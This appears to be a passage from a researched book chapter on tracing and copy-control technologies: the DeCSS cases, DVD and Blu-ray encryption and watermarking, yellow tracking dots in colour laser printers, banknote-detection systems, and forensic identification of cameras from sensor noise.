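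The Supreme Court of California considered only the free-speech question in *DVD Copy Control v. Bunner* (2003). It found no constitutional bar to the order, provided that trade secret law justified it, and sent the case back for a decision on that point. In February 2004 the California Court of Appeal decided that it did not. There was no evidence that CSS had still been secret when Bunner posted the program, and strong evidence that it was no longer secret by the time of the lawsuit. Reverse engineering is not in itself an improper way to learn a secret, and the evidence that Johansen had broken a contract was thin. The judges shared the trial court's worry that anyone could destroy a valuable secret by posting it online, but concluded that an order against disclosure could no longer protect anything.

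Norwegian prosecutors charged Johansen under an older criminal law against breaking into other people's data. Marks and Turnbull had complained in December 1999 that Norway, like many countries, had not yet passed an anti-circumvention law. An Oslo court acquitted Johansen in January 2003, and an appeal court acquitted him again that December. He had bought the discs and was entitled to see what was on them, so he had not broken into anyone else's data. The prosecutors then dropped the case, and Norway passed an anti-circumvention law in 2005.

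The studios therefore won under section 1201 and lost under the older laws. Trade secret protection ends once the secret is widely known, and a law against breaking in does not cover people who open their own discs. Section 1201 avoids both problems because it applies to the tool, regardless of whether the lock is still secret or who owns the disc. The New York judgment still did not remove DeCSS from the internet. Kaplan knew the program was widely available and hoped the ruling would deter others.

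### Why DVDs went on selling

The DVD format kept growing for years after DeCSS, although the DVD CCA had claimed in its lawsuit that the piracy DeCSS allowed was "fatal to the DVD video format". By August 2000, ten months after the break, studios had released more than 4,000 films on DVD in the United States and more than five million American households owned a player. Both numbers were growing quickly. American spending on DVDs kept rising until about 2006, and the DVD CCA later counted more than 80,000 encrypted titles.

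These figures show that the DVD format kept growing after CSS was broken. They don't show how much the studios would have earned if CSS had held, and the DVD was a new product that would probably have grown fast either way. Three explanations for its success make different predictions, which we can partly test against the record.

The law did not make DeCSS hard to find, but it did stop companies from selling copying tools to ordinary customers. In February 2004 a federal court in California ordered 321 Studios to stop selling its popular DVD-copying program, which was available in shops, and the company closed that summer. People could download a copying program from a foreign website, but they could not buy a machine with a copy button from a well-known manufacturer.

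Convenience better explains the first few years. A 56-kilobit-per-second home modem running at full speed would have needed more than a day to download a 650-megabyte film. An MP3 song took minutes, and CD sales in the United States began to fall around 2000. The comparison isn't clean, because CDs also had no encryption and made buyers take whole albums. Still, the DVD was a better product than the videotape it replaced, and for several years copying one was more trouble than buying or renting it. This advantage shrank as connections became faster, yet DVD sales continued to rise for a few more years.

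The licence explains why mainstream players kept obeying the studios' rules after the CSS keys leaked, which neither the law nor convenience can explain by itself. Marks and Turnbull argue that the licence and the law depend on each other. If a company could legally build a player from the leaked keys, it would escape the rules that its licensed competitors had accepted, and nobody would have a reason to sign. Section 1201 removed that option in the United States, so manufacturers went on signing. The licence could also be enforced against products that used no leaked key. Kaleidescape, a licensee, sold home servers that stored copies of their owners' DVDs. The DVD CCA sued it for breach of contract, and the case ended with a settlement and an injunction that took effect in November 2014, fifteen years after CSS was broken.

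CSS had also never stopped professional pirates. At the New York trial, defence experts testified that someone could copy a disc exactly, encryption included, and play the copy in a licensed machine. The Second Circuit found the record unclear about what else might block such copies. If the experts were right, DeCSS did little for a pirate with a disc-pressing plant. It helped home users who wanted a file, though in 1999 few of them could do much with one. CSS mainly controlled who could make players, and it continued to do so after its encryption was broken.

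### What Blu-ray changed

Blu-ray discs went on sale in 2006 with a new system, the Advanced Access Content System (AACS), which studios, electronics makers and computer companies had designed together. It differs from CSS in two main ways. First, it uses 128-bit keys and a public cipher that cryptographers had already examined. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many possible values as a 40-bit one, so nobody can find it by trying them all. Second, the licensing body can revoke a player. Every disc carries a block of data from which players work out the key they need, and the body revokes a player by changing the block on later discs so that player can no longer get the key.

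Attackers bypassed the stronger cipher without breaking it. In the winter of 2006–07, members of an online forum extracted keys from PC player software, the same kind of product that had exposed CSS. In February 2007 one of them published a key that helped to open every disc then on sale, both Blu-ray and its short-lived rival HD DVD, which also used AACS. When the licensing body sent legal notices to websites that had printed the key, thousands more people repeated it. On 1 May 2007 the news site Digg, which had been deleting posts containing the key, gave in to its users and stopped.

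Then, in the first real test of revocation, the maker of an affected program issued an update with new keys, and discs released from late May carried a new block that shut out the old keys. This was a clear improvement on CSS, because owners of the software had to download an update but nobody had to throw away a player. But discs already sold could still be decrypted with the old key, since no one could change the data pressed into them. By the end of May, a replacement key was public too.

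Revocation also depends on knowing which key has leaked. Companies that sold copying programs learned to keep extracted keys on their own servers, where the licensing body could not see them. The designers of AACS had foreseen this and added a way to trace copies. A studio can put several versions of short scenes on a disc, each readable by a different group of players, so that a pirate copy would help identify the player it came from. This works only if investigators can collect enough copies and studios pay to prepare the extra scenes. Legal action helped a little. In 2014 a federal court in New York ordered the Chinese maker of a popular copying program to stop selling it in the United States, but customers elsewhere could still get it.

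### The missing watermark and Cinavia

Even perfect encryption stops protecting a film once a player has decrypted it, so the DVD's designers planned to back up CSS with a copy-control watermark, for which the industry had requested proposals in the late 1990s. The CSS licence already required players to refuse a film that had once been encrypted and no longer was, but they could recognise such a film only by a single bit in the disc's data, which Marks and Turnbull call "highly unreliable". The watermark was meant to replace that bit with a mark in the picture that would survive copying. Licensed players would have had to look for it in any unencrypted film.

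A working group tested the proposals, and two rival groups of companies combined theirs in 2001, but the DVD CCA never adopted a mark. Marks and Turnbull describe one obstacle. A device recognizes encrypted content because it must decrypt it before doing anything else, but a watermark is invisible, so the device has to search everything that passes through it. Computer companies disliked this burden. The delay probably mattered too, since every year added millions of players with no detector, as had happened with MP3 players.

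From February 2012, the AACS licence required new Blu-ray players to detect Cinavia, a watermark hidden in a film's soundtrack. Its maker, Verance, also made the watermark that the music industry had chosen for portable players. Studios put one code on cinema soundtracks and another on home discs. A player that detects the cinema code stops playback, since no home copy of that soundtrack can be lawful. If it detects the home code, it checks whether the film is on a properly encrypted disc, and if not, it stops playback or mutes the sound.

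Cinavia doesn't need a fragile mark like the one in the music industry's scheme, because a film that has Cinavia's mark but no encryption must be a copy. The mark is robust enough to survive recording through a microphone, so a licensed player can recognise a film recorded in a cinema, which encryption could not do.

Cinavia still protects only against people who play copies on licensed Blu-ray players. A computer program, phone or cheap media box without an AACS licence doesn't have to look for the mark and plays the copy normally. Cinavia also shares the music scheme's weaknesses, since players accept unmarked films and anyone who owns a player can use it to test whether the mark has been removed. By the mid-2010s several companies were advertising programs that removed the mark.

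## Tracking dots in colour laser printers

In the early 1990s, colour copiers and laser printers became good enough to forge banknotes. Manufacturers responded mainly by making forgers traceable, whereas CSS and Cinavia restrict what people can do with machines they own. The copiers and printers add a pattern of tiny yellow dots, called a machine identification code, to each colour page to identify the machine that produced it. Manufacturers and governments ran the scheme for about eleven years without telling the people who bought the printers.

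### From the page to the buyer

The dots are yellow and less than a millimetre across, which makes them hard to see on white paper. The best-understood version comes from Xerox's DocuColor machines. According to EFF's *DocuColor Tracking Dot Decoding Guide*, the printer uses a grid of 15 columns and 8 rows, and each position either has a dot or is blank. One row and one column are used only to detect reading errors, such as a dot hidden by dirt. The remaining positions can hold 14 numbers between 0 and 127, of which Xerox typically used about ten. These numbers give the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing.

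The printer repeats this grid over the whole page. In a records request to the US Secret Service, which investigates counterfeiting, EFF (2005) described the Xerox pattern as half an inch by one inch. A US letter page could hold 187 copies edge to edge, or dozens with gaps between them. A torn strip or a cropped scan can therefore still contain a complete code, and an investigator who cannot read one copy can try another. Canon arranged its dots in a different shape, and the details vary by maker and model.

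The code does not identify a person, so investigators need the makers' and dealers' records to trace a page to a buyer. *Tracking dots in printers*, a history compiled from government documents, describes how this worked in the 1990s. Police scanned a suspect banknote on an ordinary PC and ran a program called BITMAP, which apparently identified only the manufacturer. They then called that company's designated contact, who identified the machine at no charge. The maker or the dealer could look up who had bought it.

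The magazine PC World reported in October 2004 that Dutch railway police had used this route against a large ticket-forging operation. The records existed for ordinary business reasons, so the last step needed no special preparation. In 2005 OUT-LAW, a legal news service, asked the British online retailer dabs.com about the dots. The company had not known about them, but it tracked stock by serial number, and its spokesperson said "we could trace the delivery address."

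The chain depends on those records. A second-hand sale can break it, and a serial number from a copy shop or a large office leads to a building with hundreds of possible users. The code is still useful in these cases, because two forged notes whose dots encode the same printer serial number came from the same machine, whoever owns it. Investigators can also compare the time of printing with other records, such as a print server's log.

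### The makers' "voluntary arrangement"

The scheme began as a bargain between European central banks and copier manufacturers. The banks feared that cheap colour copying would let small businesses and households print money, and the manufacturers feared that governments would respond by restricting or banning their machines. The banks negotiated through a study group on colour copying, which later expanded to include Japan and North America under the name SSG-2. The manufacturers, almost all Japanese at the time, negotiated through their trade body, the Japan Business Machine Makers Association.

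The association proposed what the documents call a "voluntary arrangement". Each manufacturer would make its machines add the dots and would send the association a yearly list of codes, which the association would compile for the police. The arrangement seems to have started in 1993. By 1998, police in about 23 countries were receiving the decoding software from Japan on floppy disks.

The arrangement may not have been entirely voluntary. *Tracking dots in printers* treats the offer as a way of avoiding compulsion, which fits what the makers stood to lose. The arrangement was also mildly enforced. By 1997 SSG-2 was collecting information on which companies were slow to help, and it told the Secret Service to refer complaints about response times to the association. Nobody had to threaten a lawsuit, because a company that refused would have faced pressure from its competitors, the central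 banks and the police at the same time.

Printer makers had an easier task than the music companies in SDMI. There were few of them, one association represented most of them, and they did not need their customers' cooperation, because a colour printer that adds invisible dots prints just as well. Secrecy removed the remaining market pressure, since customers who didn't know about the dots could not look for a printer without them.

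Europol, the European Union's police agency, later became a centre for this work. In 2000 it was building a register of information on notes from traceable colour copiers, and by 2003 it had persuaded the Council of the European Union to fund a "BITMAP intelligence centre", whose database would include personal data about companies and people. The paper sent to the Council said the method was based on identifying "offset processes" used for counterfeiting. Offset is a different printing technique, so a minister was unlikely to guess from that phrase that ordinary office printers were marking every colour page. By 2009 Europol was decoding patterns and training police for countries that asked. Czech police experts named Ukraine and Turkey among the most frequent outside users, and Europol staff helped to train Russian officers.

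The uses of the dots also widened. By 2007, according to the same history, Europol was handling more requests about documents than about forged euros. No other source confirms that comparison, and "documents" could cover forged permits as well as anonymous letters. Forging a train ticket is similar to forging a banknote, so the shift does not necessarily mean that police were using the dots against dissidents. But neither the technology nor any published rule limited the dots to tracing counterfeit money.

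### How the public found out

PC World reported the Dutch case in October 2004 and the American use of the dots a month later. Lorelei Pagano, a counterfeiting specialist at the Secret Service, told the magazine that the agency drew information from the markings only in criminal cases. Xerox acknowledged providing the dots but indicated that only the Secret Service could read them.

That claim lasted less than a year. EFF asked supporters to send in test pages from their printers, and a small team, including a staff technologist, an intern and two volunteers, compared the patterns and worked out the DocuColor code. EFF's *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print* announced the result in October 2005, and BetaNews' *EFF* (2005) reported it on 18 October.

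The team could do this because the DocuColor code's only secret was its format. If the makers had followed Kerckhoffs's rule and encrypted the serial number so that only the holder of a key could read it, EFF would have found dots but no serial number. Instead, one group's decoding let anyone with a magnifying glass learn when any DocuColor page was printed and on which machine, though they still needed the maker's or dealer's records to learn who had bought the machine. Tracing still worked as well as before on forgers who had not heard about the decoding or did not think about it. But the scheme had lost its secrecy, which also protects the trackers that US authorities have hidden in some shipments of AI chips.

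EFF then tried to find out how widely manufacturers had adopted the dots. About two-thirds of the nearly 200 entries on its list are marked as showing dots, but none of the 14 Oki models or four Samsung models showed any. Tom's Hardware's *Electronic Frontier Foundation decodes printer tracking dots* quoted Seth Schoen, EFF's staff technologist, as having seen them on Dell printers costing as little as $299.

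A "no" on EFF's list means only that the testers saw no yellow dots, and the printer could mark its pages in some other way. A "yes" means that they saw dots that looked deliberate, whether or not they could read them. The sample consisted of whatever machines supporters and testers could reach, so the two-thirds figure may not hold for all printers in use.

EFF requested records from ten federal agencies, and in December 2008 the Bureau of Engraving and Printing, which prints US banknotes, released some documents. In 2015 EFF wrote that documents it had obtained suggested a secret agreement covering all the major makers of colour laser printers, though it could not confirm this. By 2017 it thought all recent commercial models probably carried some tracking code, not necessarily in yellow dots, and it no longer updates its list of printers. It knows of no deliberate serial-number code in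 pages from other kinds of printer, including most home inkjets.

Dresden University of Technology's *Yellow dots identify printers* (2018) describes the largest published test, in which Timo Richter and Stephan Escher examined 1,286 prints from 141 printers by 18 manufacturers. Some of the prints came from a German collection dating from 2005. Richter and Escher found pattern types that nobody had described before and wrote a program that reads the code automatically. It can also mask the dots so that they no longer identify the printer. Richter, who built the program for a master's thesis, wanted to protect whistleblowers in companies and public bodies.

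The researchers also asked the manufacturers about the dots. Most declined to comment. One referred them to Germany's central bank and to the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, an association of central banks, but neither could tell them anything. There was still no official account of the scheme twenty-five years after it began and thirteen years after EFF read the first code.

Richter, Escher and colleagues (2018), in *Forensic Analysis and Anonymisation of Printed Documents*, also explain why investigators value an added mark. Natural flaws in a printer's output, like those the Purdue engineers measured, usually identify only the model, and many things in the printing process disturb them. The dots identify the individual machine, and nearly all modern colour laser printers add them. Richter and colleagues therefore propose using both methods, so that investigators can still identify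 the model when the dots are missing.

The masking program is a class break of a sort, but it is hard to tell how much it has weakened the scheme. Neither the Secret Service nor Europol appears to have published how many cases the dots have solved, so outsiders cannot compare the years before and after its release. The people most likely to use the program already know about the dots and fear being traced. They include careful whistleblowers and forgers, but probably not the many opportunists who copy a banknote on the office machine.

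### The Reality Winner case

The best-known story about the dots concerns Reality Winner, a contractor at a US intelligence facility in Georgia, who mailed a classified report on Russian hacking to the news site The Intercept in May 2017. According to the FBI's own account, Winner was identified another way, but many accounts credit the dots. TU Dresden's announcement repeats that claim, qualified with "reportedly".

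*Criminal Complaint* (Garrick, 2017), the sworn statement of the FBI agent who sought the arrest warrant, describes how Winner was identified. On 30 May The Intercept gave a copy of the report to the agency that had written it, to check that it was genuine. Agency staff saw that the pages looked folded or creased, which suggested that someone had printed the report and carried it out by hand. They checked who had opened the file and found that six people had printed it. They then searched those people's desk computers and found that one of them, Winner, had been in email contact with the news site. The agency notified the FBI on 1 June. When Garrick visited Winner's home on 3 June, Winner admitted to printing and mailing the report.

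Garrick never mentions the dots. Outside experts found them after The Intercept published the document on 5 June (Fortune, 2017). The scan had preserved the pattern, and Robert Graham, a security researcher, decoded it with EFF's published method. He obtained a serial number and a printing date of 9 May 2017, which matches the date in the complaint.

The printing records and the emails were therefore enough to identify Winner without the dots, but investigators may still have used them. The agency had its copy of the document for two days before it called the FBI, and Garrick wrote that the statement did not include everything the FBI knew. Winner pleaded guilty in 2018 and received a sentence of five years and three months, so no trial examined how the investigators had worked.

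Six people had printed the report, and dots giving the time and the machine could have picked out one print job among theirs, provided that the agency's logs recorded times as well as names. An employer that logs every print job already knows most of what the dots could reveal, so the dots matter most when there is no such log, as with a forged note printed at home.

The case also showed that someone can copy the dots. On 7 June a document that looked like a top-secret agency report reached the tip line of Rachel Maddow, an American television presenter. Her staff concluded it was a forgery. emptywheel's *Maddow’s Forgery and Mistaken Timing* recounts that the signs included printer dots and a crease that appeared to match those on the document Winner had leaked. The forger had apparently used the published scan as a template.

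An investigator who trusted those dots would have traced the forgery to Winner's workplace. A code with no key cannot prevent this, because a copied pattern is as readable as the original, and anyone who knows the format can in principle make up a new one. Encrypting the serial number would stop people from inventing codes but not from copying a real one. The dots are therefore more useful for leading police to a particular machine than for proving that a page came from it.

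### No statute behind the dots

No known statute in the United States or the European Union requires printers to add the dots. An analysis quoted in *Analysis of Printer Watermarking Techniques* (Schneier, 2014) found no US law that obliges companies to track their customers this way, and none that stops them from ending the practice or letting customers opt out. EFF complained in 2005 that no law prevented the government from misusing the information.

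The scheme is harder to challenge because no law requires it. EFF's main objection is that the dots undermine the right to anonymous speech, and it calls them an "end run" around that right. The US Supreme Court gave the right strong protection in 1995, when it struck down an Ohio ban on anonymous election leaflets. But the First Amendment restrains governments, and private companies add the dots under an agreement that the public has never seen. A statute requiring the dots would have needed a public debate first, and opponents could have challenged it in court.

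Satu Hassi, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, asked the European Commission whether printer makers' practices and their disclosures to customers complied with EU law on data protection and consumer protection. Frattini (2008), in *Answer given by Mr Frattini on behalf of the Commission*, replied that the Commission knew of no national or European law specifically on tracking mechanisms in printers and copiers. He added that the tracking information did not necessarily relate to an identifiable person. To the extent that it did, he wrote, processing it "may give rise to the violation of fundamental human rights", namely privacy and private life, and might also breach the right to the protection of personal data.

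OUT-LAW's *Commissioner says printers could break human rights law* emphasised the warning, but the Commissioner's answer depended on whether a serial number identifies someone. The reply from dabs.com suggests that it often can when a private customer buys a printer by post. The EU's Court of Justice has since held, in a 2016 case about internet addresses, that a number can be personal data even if someone else holds the records that link it to a name, provided there are means reasonably likely to be used to obtain them. That reasoning would seem to cover a serial number held by police who can ask the printer's maker about it. The dots would not automatically be unlawful, since data protection law allows some processing for the investigation of crime, but their use would require a legal basis and some openness towards the people concerned.

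### Machines that refuse to copy banknotes

The central banks relied on banknote recognition as well as tracing. Xerox told German customers in a product sheet, quoted by EFF, that its DocuColor 5252 put a hidden mark on each copy and had a system that recognises banknotes, and that both protections were installed at the demand of numerous governments.

The second system, banknote recognition, is a blocking scheme. The central bank puts the mark on the money and the copier contains the detector, whereas with tracking dots the printer adds the mark and the police have the detector. In 2002 Markus Kuhn, who co-wrote the Cambridge survey on information hiding, noticed that a colour copier would not reproduce euro notes and traced this to a repeated group of five small circles in the design. The same circles appear on many other currencies.

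Image software later began to detect banknotes too. Early in 2004, users of Photoshop, Adobe's picture editor, discovered that the new version would not open some images of banknotes. Adobe confirmed that, at the request of the central banks, it had added a detector developed by their Counterfeit Deterrence Group. Steven Murdoch, then a researcher at Cambridge, found that this detector did not depend on the five circles, so the copiers and the software evidently detect different features.

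Blocking interferes with honest users, so it drew complaints that tracing had avoided. American law allows colour pictures of banknotes if they are one-sided and clearly larger or smaller than real money, but a designer preparing such a picture could find that the program would not open the scan. A detector can recognise a banknote but not the purpose of the scan. The dots avoid this problem because a person examines the page only after there is reason to suspect a crime. Users also notice blocking the first time it stops them, so the central banks could never have kept it as quiet as the dots.

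Still, banknote recognition has fared better than the music industry's attempt at blocking. Few customers want to copy money, so manufacturers lose almost no sales by refusing to let them. The central banks also control every genuine note and can put the mark on each new series, whereas the record labels had to keep billions of unmarked CDs playable. But the central banks cannot control the equipment. Older versions of Photoshop and other programs without the detector open a scanned banknote like any other picture. If the forger then prints it on a colour laser printer, the dots remain for the police to find.

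## Identifying a camera from its sensor noise

Printer makers had to agree to add tracking dots, but investigators can trace a digital photograph to its camera without anyone's agreement. Small flaws in a camera's sensor leave the same faint pattern in every picture the camera takes. Forensic papers call this pattern photo-response non-uniformity, or PRNU. An examiner who has the camera, or enough of its pictures, can measure the pattern and look for it in a picture of unknown origin.

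Engineers at Binghamton University developed the method in the mid-2000s. *Research links digital images, cameras* (Barker, 2006) presented it as a way to convict people who make sexual images of children, and compared it to matching a bullet to a gun by the scratches on the bullet. Jessica Fridrich, one of the engineers, told Barker that defendants often claimed the pictures had not come from their camera or did not show real children. A match with the defendant's camera would answer the first claim and weaken the second.

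### A flaw in every pixel

A camera sensor is a grid of light-sensitive cells that each turn light into an electrical current. Manufacturing is never perfectly even, so some cells respond slightly too strongly and others slightly too weakly. A cell that reads 1% too high gives 101 when it should give 100, and 202 when it should give 200. Each cell makes the same proportional error in every picture, and together these errors form a pattern that differs even between two cameras of the same model.

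Martin, Maxion and Newman (2024), in *Forensic Camera Identification*, give the standard model:

I = I₀ + I₀K + Θ

Here I is the recorded picture, I₀ is the scene as a flawless sensor would have recorded it, K is the fingerprint, and Θ is all other noise. K has one small number for each pixel (0.01 for the cell above), which is multiplied by that pixel's value in I₀, so the pattern is stronger in bright areas than in dark ones. The newer method works on ordinary photographs, whereas an earlier technique worked only on very dark pictures because it relied on the stray current that cells produce in darkness.

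Nobody can observe I₀ or K directly. The examiner runs the picture through a filter F that removes fine noise, then subtracts the result from the original, which leaves W = I − F(I). This remainder contains the fingerprint, but also random noise and bits of the scene that the filter missed, and in a single picture they drown the fingerprint out. The examiner therefore combines many pictures from the same camera, 30 in the tests by Martin and colleagues:

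K̂ = ΣWᵢIᵢ / ΣIᵢ²

Without other noise, W would equal I times K, and dividing W by I would give the fingerprint from one picture. With noise, each picture gives only a rough estimate, so the formula averages these estimates, giving brighter pictures more weight. Random noise varies from picture to picture, so averaging mostly cancels it out. With 30 equally bright pictures, it shrinks by a factor of √30, or about 5.5, while the fingerprint stays the same size.

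Averaging also keeps anything else that recurs in every picture, including patterns that don't come from the sensor. JPEG compression and the step in which a camera fills in missing colour values both leave regular traces, which cameras of the same model share. The standard method filters these out, which works for shared patterns that engineers know about.

### Scoring a match

To test a picture, the examiner extracts its noise W and correlates it with I × K̂, the pattern that the camera should have left in that picture. The correlation is high when the values in the two grids rise and fall together. The examiner shifts one grid against the other and recalculates the correlation at each offset. If the camera took the picture, the correlation should jump at the correct alignment and stay near zero elsewhere. The score, called the peak-to-correlation energy, is the squared correlation at the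 peak divided by the average squared correlation at the other offsets.

Examiners usually declare a match when the score exceeds 60. Two unrelated patterns compared at one fixed alignment would score about 1 on average, so a score of 60 means a correlation about 7.7 times (roughly the square root of 60) the typical size for unrelated patterns. If chance correlations follow a bell curve, one that large should occur about once in 100 trillion comparisons. Searching many offsets makes a chance match more likely, but still very rare. Nearly all the false matches found in tests must therefore have another cause, such as a pattern that two cameras share or a mislabeled picture.

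### The tests of 2006 and 2009

Jan Lukáš, Fridrich and Miroslav Goljan published the founding paper, *Digital Camera Identification from Sensor Pattern Noise*, in 2006. They treated the fingerprint as a watermark and looked for it with the same kind of detector. Schneier (2006), in *Digital Cameras Have Unique Fingerprints*, quoted a news article reporting that Fridrich's laboratory had analysed 2,700 pictures from nine cameras and linked each one to the right camera. Nine cameras are too few to show how often two cameras among thousands would have similar fingerprints. A reader commented under Schneier's post that this might depend on whether the nine were different models, an issue that later became the method's main problem.

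In *Large scale test of sensor fingerprint camera identification*, Goljan, Fridrich and Filler (2009) tested 1,053,580 pictures from about 6,900 cameras covering 150 models. They downloaded the pictures from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, to avoid buying thousands of cameras. Based on the scores, they recommended the threshold of 60, at which the method missed 2.38% of true matches (about 1 in 42) and declared a false match in 0.0024% of comparisons with a wrong camera (about 1 in 42,000).

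People tend to post their best pictures on Flickr, so the sample contained few that were badly exposed. Martin and colleagues tested 8,400 pictures from 28 phones, some of them deliberately too dark or too bright. On normally exposed pictures, the method found every true match and declared a false match 0.08% of the time. That is about 33 times the 2009 rate, although their sample was much smaller. On dark pictures it declared a false match about once in 185 comparisons, and on bright ones it missed 17% of the true matches. They could not rerun the 2009 test because its data are no longer available.

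### One suspect or a million cameras

At the 2009 rates, a match is strong evidence against a single suspect. It is about 41,000 times (0.9762 / 0.000024) as likely if the suspect's camera took the picture as if another camera did. An investigator who first gave the suspect's camera a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the source should raise that to about 98% after a match.

A database search is different because many cameras that did not take the picture could match it by chance. Kirchner (2022), an overview of sensor fingerprints, describes the basic procedure as comparing a picture with stored fingerprints from a set of candidate cameras. If the set held a million cameras and included the right one, the search would return about 24 false matches and usually the true one. Each match would have about a 4% chance of being correct, so a match alone would be weak evidence against a camera's owner.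 The search would still be useful because it would cut a million cameras to about 25, which police could check against other evidence, such as where each owner was.

A score doesn't directly show a court how strongly it supports a match. Ferrara, Haraksim and Beslay propose converting it into a ratio like the 41,000 above in *Performance Evaluation of Source Camera Attribution by Using Likelihood Ratio Methods* (2021). The size of the ratio depends on which other cameras the examiner considers. If a picture's metadata names a phone model and the suspect owns that model, the rival explanation is usually that another phone of the same model took the picture. The relevant false-match rate is then the one between phones of that model, which can be much higher than the average over all cameras.

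### Courts and forensic guidance

Prosecutors have used the method in court. *A leak in PRNU based source identification* (Iuliani, Fontani and Piva, 2020) cites United States v. Railey, a 2011 criminal case in the federal court for the Southern District of Alabama, as an example. Martin and colleagues describe the 2009 procedure as court-approved.

Under Rule 702, the side that calls an expert in US federal court must show it is more likely than not that the testimony rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and that the expert applied those methods reliably to the case. In *Daubert* (1993), the Supreme Court listed questions for judges to consider, including whether anyone has tested the method, whether it has a known error rate, and whether other scientists accept it. Some state courts still use the older *Frye* test, under which judges consider only whether the method is generally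 accepted.

The 2009 test helped on the *Daubert* questions because it supplied published error rates and a fixed threshold. It helps less with the requirement that the expert apply the method reliably to the case, because its rates describe the well-exposed pictures that people posted on Flickr before 2009 and may not apply to a dark picture from a new phone. Judges may also weigh the *Daubert* questions differently, and an appeals court overturns a trial judge's decision only for abuse of discretion. So a ruling that admits the method in one trial doesn't settle whether the next judge will admit it.

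Court precedents on sensor noise seem to be scarce. *Legal and Scientific Support Related to the Admissibility of Image Examinations* (2025), from the US Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence, helps forensic examiners prepare for challenges in court. The six cases it lists as legal support for image authentication all concern metadata, though its scientific references include a 2007 paper on identifying camcorders by their sensor noise.

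SWGDE's *Best Practices for Image Authentication* (2025) treats sensor noise as one check alongside the file's format, its metadata and the visible scene. In its worked example, police download images of suspected child abuse that carry no camera make, model or serial number, and then seize two phones from a suspect's home. The analyst gets permission to take new pictures with both phones, because doing so changes the data on them, and compares the noise in these pictures with the noise in the downloaded images. Based on the correlation values, the analyst forms the opinion that one of the phones took the images. A second trained examiner then reviews the work independently.

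The same guidance warns that failing to find a match does not clear a camera, which fits the missed matches in the tests. It also tells examiners not to state a numerical probability without a proper scientific basis, which has become harder to provide for recent phones.

### Phones that share a pattern

Until about 2020, researchers worried mainly about missed matches. Phones increasingly build a picture from several frames. The hand moves between frames, so the phone shifts each one to line up the scene, which misaligns the sensor's noise pattern across the frames. Video stabilisation and lens-distortion correction disturb the pattern in similar ways. These operations make a fingerprint harder to find, but they should not make one phone's fingerprint look like another's.

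Iuliani and colleagues found that the fingerprints of different phones could match. They gathered more than 33,000 Flickr pictures from 45 phone models and 25 camera models, all fairly recent, and compared pictures with the fingerprints of other people's devices of the same model. Results for many models were in line with the 2009 test. The false match rate was zero for the Galaxy S9 and 0.1% for the iPhone 11, but 8.5% for the iPhone 11 Pro and 18.1% for the Galaxy S10 at its 12-megapixel setting. For the Huawei Mate 20 Pro it was 27.4% at 20 megapixels and zero at 40. The Fujifilm X-T30, a conventional camera, matched the wrong unit 99.2% of the time, and serial numbers in the files confirmed that the pictures came from different cameras.

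At the Galaxy S10's false-match rate, a match would be only about five times as likely if the suspect's phone took the picture as if another S10 did, even if the method still finds 98% of true matches. That is far weaker evidence than a ratio of 41,000. Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because on the affected models pictures from the wrong phone often scored well above the typical picture from the right one.

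The researchers could explain only some of these results. Most of the iPhone 11 Pro's false matches involved portrait mode, in which software blurs the background and leaves a synthetic pattern, so phones of the same model share part of their apparent fingerprint. Some of the Huawei results suggested that the way the phones combine neighbouring pixels caused the false matches, but another Huawei model combined them the same way and had none. No camera setting, software version or type of scene explained the Galaxy results.

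Police around the world already used the method when these results appeared. The Netherlands Forensic Institute had developed a program for it, and an Italian firm, Amped Software, sold another. One of the paper's three authors, Marco Fontani, worked for Amped, so the findings could hurt his employer's business. The results may overstate the problem for a typical case, because some models had only a handful of owners in the sample. They still show that camera fingerprints, as the standard method measures them, are not always unique.

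*Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images* (Vázquez-Padín, Pérez-González and Martín-del-Río, 2025) reports that diagonal patterns in pictures from several Galaxy S and A models produce false matches. Other researchers found that Adobe's software leaves a hidden pattern, which can make edited pictures from different cameras look related. An examiner who knows the cause can exclude the affected pictures or try to remove the pattern, but has to repeat the analysis for each maker's processing.

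Assessments of the method now depend on the equipment being considered. *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images* questions its future as the forensic standard, while *PRNU-Bench* (2025), a new set of test pictures for camera identification, still calls PRNU one of the most reliable ways to identify a device. Both can be right, because a sensor's flaws remain physically distinctive even where a phone's software hides them.

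Loison, Bammey and colleagues (2026), in *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?*, tested whether those flaws remain detectable under the processing. They used 1,200 pictures from 30 phones, ten each from the iPhone 17 Pro Max, Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra and Google Pixel 10 Pro line. They compared only phones of the same model running the same software, which is the hardest case. The usual threshold of 60 could not separate the right phone from the wrong ones. To let only 5% of wrong comparisons through, they had to raise it to between 213 and 2,652, depending on the phone and its software. The standard score then found between 11% and 53% of the true matches.

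The researchers then corrected the candidate phone's score by comparing the picture with other phones of the same model and software and subtracting the average of those scores. A pattern that all the phones share raises every score, so the subtraction removes much of its effect. Speaker-recognition engineers have long used a similar correction. With the corrected score, the researchers found between 44% and 94% of the true matches at the same 5% false-match rate. The largest gain was on iPhones running iOS 26.1, from 11.2% to 93.8%.

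These figures show that individual fingerprints survive in new phones, but they aren't yet usable as evidence in court. A false-match rate of 5% is far too high for forensic work, and the groups of identical phones were small, with two to six phones each. The test also always included the phone that had taken the picture. When the researchers scored a wrong phone, the right phone's high score usually entered the average and lowered the wrong phone's result. In a real case the right phone may belong to a stranger, and its score would be missing from the average. Loison and colleagues say the corrected score is not yet suitable for operational use.

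SWGDE's worked example could have the same problem, because the analyst compares the images only with the two seized phones. If those phones belong to a model with a strong shared pattern, a high correlation may reflect that pattern more than the suspect's particular phone. Comparing the images with several other phones of that model would reveal this.

### Planted fingerprints

A sensor fingerprint does not depend on a secret, so anyone with enough pictures from a camera can estimate it, and many people publish hundreds of their own pictures. In 2006, Schneier asked whether someone could use such pictures to make another image appear to come from the same camera, and guessed that it would be relatively easy. A forger who managed this could frame the camera's owner, much as copied printer dots can point to the wrong machine.

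Goljan, Fridrich and Chen, in *Sensor Noise Camera Identification*, developed the triangle test, which the owner can use to expose such a forgery. A fingerprint estimated from a limited set of pictures also contains some of the random noise from those pictures, and this noise ends up in the forgery. The forged image therefore resembles the forger's source pictures more closely than ordinary pictures from the same camera would. The owner probably still has some of these source pictures and can check for the extra resemblance. The researchers also adapted the test for an owner who has none of the forger's source pictures but has at least two forged images.

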